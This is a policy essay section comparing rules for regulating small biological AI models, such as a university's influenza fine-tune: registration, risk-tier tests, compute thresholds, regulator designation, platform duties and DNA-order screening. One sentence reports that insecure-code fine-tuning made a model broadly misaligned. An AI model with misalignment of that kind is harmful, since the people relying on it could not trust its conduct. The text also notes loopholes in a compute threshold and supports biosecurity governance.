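The table shows what would happen under each alternative. Its judgements of the drawbacks are rough, because governments have tried few of these rules on biological models.

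| Rule | What the university must do | Cost to the university | What the rule would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File a short form before uploading | Hours | The model's existence, but not its danger |
| Short test | Answer screening questions, and restrict access if the risk is high | Days, then continuing staff time | This model, if the lab answers well |
| 10²³ FLOP threshold for biological models | Nothing, or a full report, depending on whose compute counts | None, or weeks | No small fine-tunes, or every fine-tune of a large model |
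| Designation by a regulator | Nothing until the regulator picks the model | None, then possibly heavy | This model, probably after others have copied it |
| Duty on large companies | Nothing | None | Nothing in this case |
| Duty on the hosting platform | Declare what the model does | An hour or so | Downloads from that platform |
| Duty on DNA suppliers | Pass identity checks when ordering DNA | Small | Orders for recognisably dangerous DNA, whatever model designed it |

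### What the exemptions protect

The strongest argument for exempting the university is cost. Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who control access to biological models and data for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Smaller organisations mentioned hosting fees, lawyers' fees for licences and the staff time to check users. Academic developers often have no money for any of this. A lab may also struggle to keep checks going when staff leave or when the student who built the model graduates.

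Openness also has scientific value because other researchers need the code, data and weights to reproduce a result or build on it. Most journals require authors to share them, so a lab that restricts its model may find it harder to publish. Checks on users also tend to favour people at well-known institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South.

But an open model can be hard to use. Few people have the computers and skills to run a model with 40 billion parameters, whereas almost anyone can use one through an online interface, or API. Google DeepMind lets anybody use AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structures, through an online interface, and lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights.

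Regulators also have limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to test models before release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. That proposal concerns about five companies, while there are more than a thousand biological tools. A draft bill would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but that would not pay for a thorough test of every university model.

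### Registration

Existing EU documentation rules already cover most of what a registration form would need. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. Legislators could ask the maker of any biological fine-tune for the same information, plus the name of the original model and the results of any tests.

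Registering every AI model would be a mistake. If an official spent ten minutes on each of the 1.86 million models in the study of Hugging Face, the task would take 310,000 hours, a year's work for about 170 people. At the same rate, the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's biological survey would take about 200 hours.

The main use of a register is to make the other rules workable. With one, a regulator would know whom to contact if the original model turned out to be dangerous. A register would not stop the influenza model from going online, and someone planning harm would not register.

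### A short test

Carter and Butchello propose a scale that a developer could apply without running experiments. The developer first considers whether the model could help with various kinds of misuse, such as altering a pathogen. Three features then raise the risk level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
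|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will bind to each other | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or DNA model, not validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | Identified users with a reason | Identified users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason |

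The influenza model would probably be at level 3 or 4, because it uses new measurements and predicts how a pathogen behaves. The lab could still publish its code, which may be enough for reviewers to judge the method, but would have to vet anyone who wanted the weights. The original DNA model would be at level 2 or higher, so under this scale its developer should not have released it to everyone either.

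The weakness is that a lab eager to publish would assess its own work. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established best practice for assigning levels, and that many developers lack the expertise in biological weapons needed for a full assessment.

A rule based on test scores would be harder to manipulate. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein design tools, and suggests that developers could control access to high-scoring combinations of model and tool. This would cover a risk that a review of the biological model alone might miss. But someone has to decide which score is too high, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that no standard thresholds exist.

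The government could run the test itself. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) includes secure facilities for evaluating open-weight and specialised biological models before deployment. If the service were free, the university would lose some time but would not have to hire experts.

Universities are used to this kind of review. A 2024 US policy required risk assessments and federal approval for certain federally funded experiments, including ones that changed how easily a pathogen spreads. The policy applied to laboratory work, so a lab could need permission to alter a virus but not to publish a model that predicted the alteration's effect.

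### The biological threshold of 2023

The United States briefly had a separate threshold for biological models. In October 2023 the White House issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. For models above either threshold, companies had to tell the government how they protected the weights and give the results of safety tests, including any related to biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

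The lower threshold had clear advantages because developers could work out in advance whether it applied, and it accounted for biological models using much less compute than general ones. Evo 2 would have been well above it.

But the duty to report on models applied only to "companies", while the order's next paragraph, on large computing clusters, covered "Companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". A university, and perhaps the non-profit institute that made Evo 2, could therefore argue that it didn't have to report on its model. The word "primarily" created another gap, because a developer could mix DNA with a larger amount of ordinary text and face the higher threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which compiled data on such models, also found potential gaps in the order.

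Fine-tunes are even harder to classify by compute. If only the university's own compute counts, the influenza model used less than 1/800 of the threshold. If the original training also counts, the model exceeds the threshold, but so does a fine-tune of the same DNA model for breeding wheat. The largest protein model in the data-filtering experiments, at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have been exempt under either way of counting. A biological threshold is useful for finding large new models, but fine-tunes also require a screening question about the added data.

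### Designating individual models

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is fair to developers because it bases their duties on what a model can do and adds none for thousands of other models.

To cover biological models, legislators would have to extend the power to models that are not general-purpose and change the test for using it. The Commission now asks whether a model matches the most advanced models in capability or impact. A model limited to influenza would do badly in that comparison, however good it was at influenza. Legislators could instead base the test on specific abilities, as RAND's index does.

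The regulator would also have to find the models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed that Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, assess biological tools by periodically reviewing the scientific literature and talking with experts. If it did this every six months, people could have been downloading the influenza model for most of that time before officials found it. Designating the model would then be too late, though it could warn other labs planning something similar. If labs had to register models before releasing them, the regulator would have a chance to act in time.

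### Placing the duty on someone else

Most American proposals place the duty on large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms make the most advanced systems. A draft federal bill would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than roughly 10²⁶ operations, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Anthropic has proposed exempting start-ups and very small companies based on revenue or research spending.

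A duty on the company can cover its small models and internal experiments, and the regulator knows whom to inspect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of three major bills in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That is feasible for ten companies but not for a thousand laboratories. A company duty also deals poorly with biological risk, because it would not apply to universities, which build most biological models. Low revenue is a good reason to make compliance cheaper, but it is not evidence that a model is safe.

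Hosting platforms are a better place to reach small developers. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require users to register and accept a licence. A law could make this compulsory for models above a certain risk level, which would spare the university from building its own system. The platform would have to pay staff to check users. But uploaders could move to another site, and the platform would mostly depend on what they said about their models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models can work only at the right chokepoints. A hosting platform can act as a chokepoint, but it no longer controls access to a model once someone has copied the file elsewhere.

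DNA suppliers can screen later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, by comparing orders with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that do this, and would enforce the requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The Belfer Center recommends going further and screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), including private ones. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reported that Congress had its first serious bipartisan bill to make screening compulsory by that spring.

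This rule leaves the university free to publish and guards against misuse of any model, including ones released years ago. Its main weakness is that screeners look for sequences resembling known threats. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it says AI systems at the time were far from making that possible. Compulsory screening could also favour large suppliers, according to Leodex's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Congress to regulate synthetic DNA sales*.

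For the influenza model, the most sensible combination is registration with a few screening questions before release, and a government test only if the answers cause concern. DNA screening is worth having whatever legislators decide about models, because it is the only rule discussed here that still works after a mistaken release.

### Where the comparison with wood fails

A power station can calculate its CO2 from the weight of the wood it burns. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is training compute, but no fixed ratio connects compute to harm. In the insecure-code experiments, similar amounts of fine-tuning made one model broadly misaligned and left others largely unaffected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when the compute used for leading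 models doubles about every six months.

Test results don't provide a common unit either. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and report formats. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nobody can measure those outcomes before a model is released. Legislators therefore can't apply to AI the reform that Searchinger and his co-authors proposed for wood, which counts all emissions at the source and then subtracts credits. They have to use categories or thresholds at some stage, if only to decide which models to test.

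Mistakes with AI models also last longer. A felled forest may take a century to recover its carbon, but in principle it can. Carter and Butchello note that once a developer has released a whole model, some version of it will probably always be available. Such a release has no comparable recovery period, so checks before release matter much more for models than for wood.

Burning wood always releases CO2, so counting it as zero leaves out a known quantity every time. Publishing an AI model may never hurt anyone, and exempting models leaves out a small chance of serious harm from a few of them. It would therefore be excessive to treat every exempt model like a power station's uncounted emissions.

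Money also matters less for AI models than for wood burning. Subsidies and savings on permits give Drax a strong reason to burn wood, while an exemption earns a model's developer nothing extra. The university only avoids paperwork and would probably have built the influenza model anyway, so ending the exemption would change how labs release models more than how many they build. But governments fund much of this research through grants and could make safe release a condition of the money. Carter and Butchello suggest a gentler version, in which funders offer free or cheap hosting to labs that control access to their riskier models.
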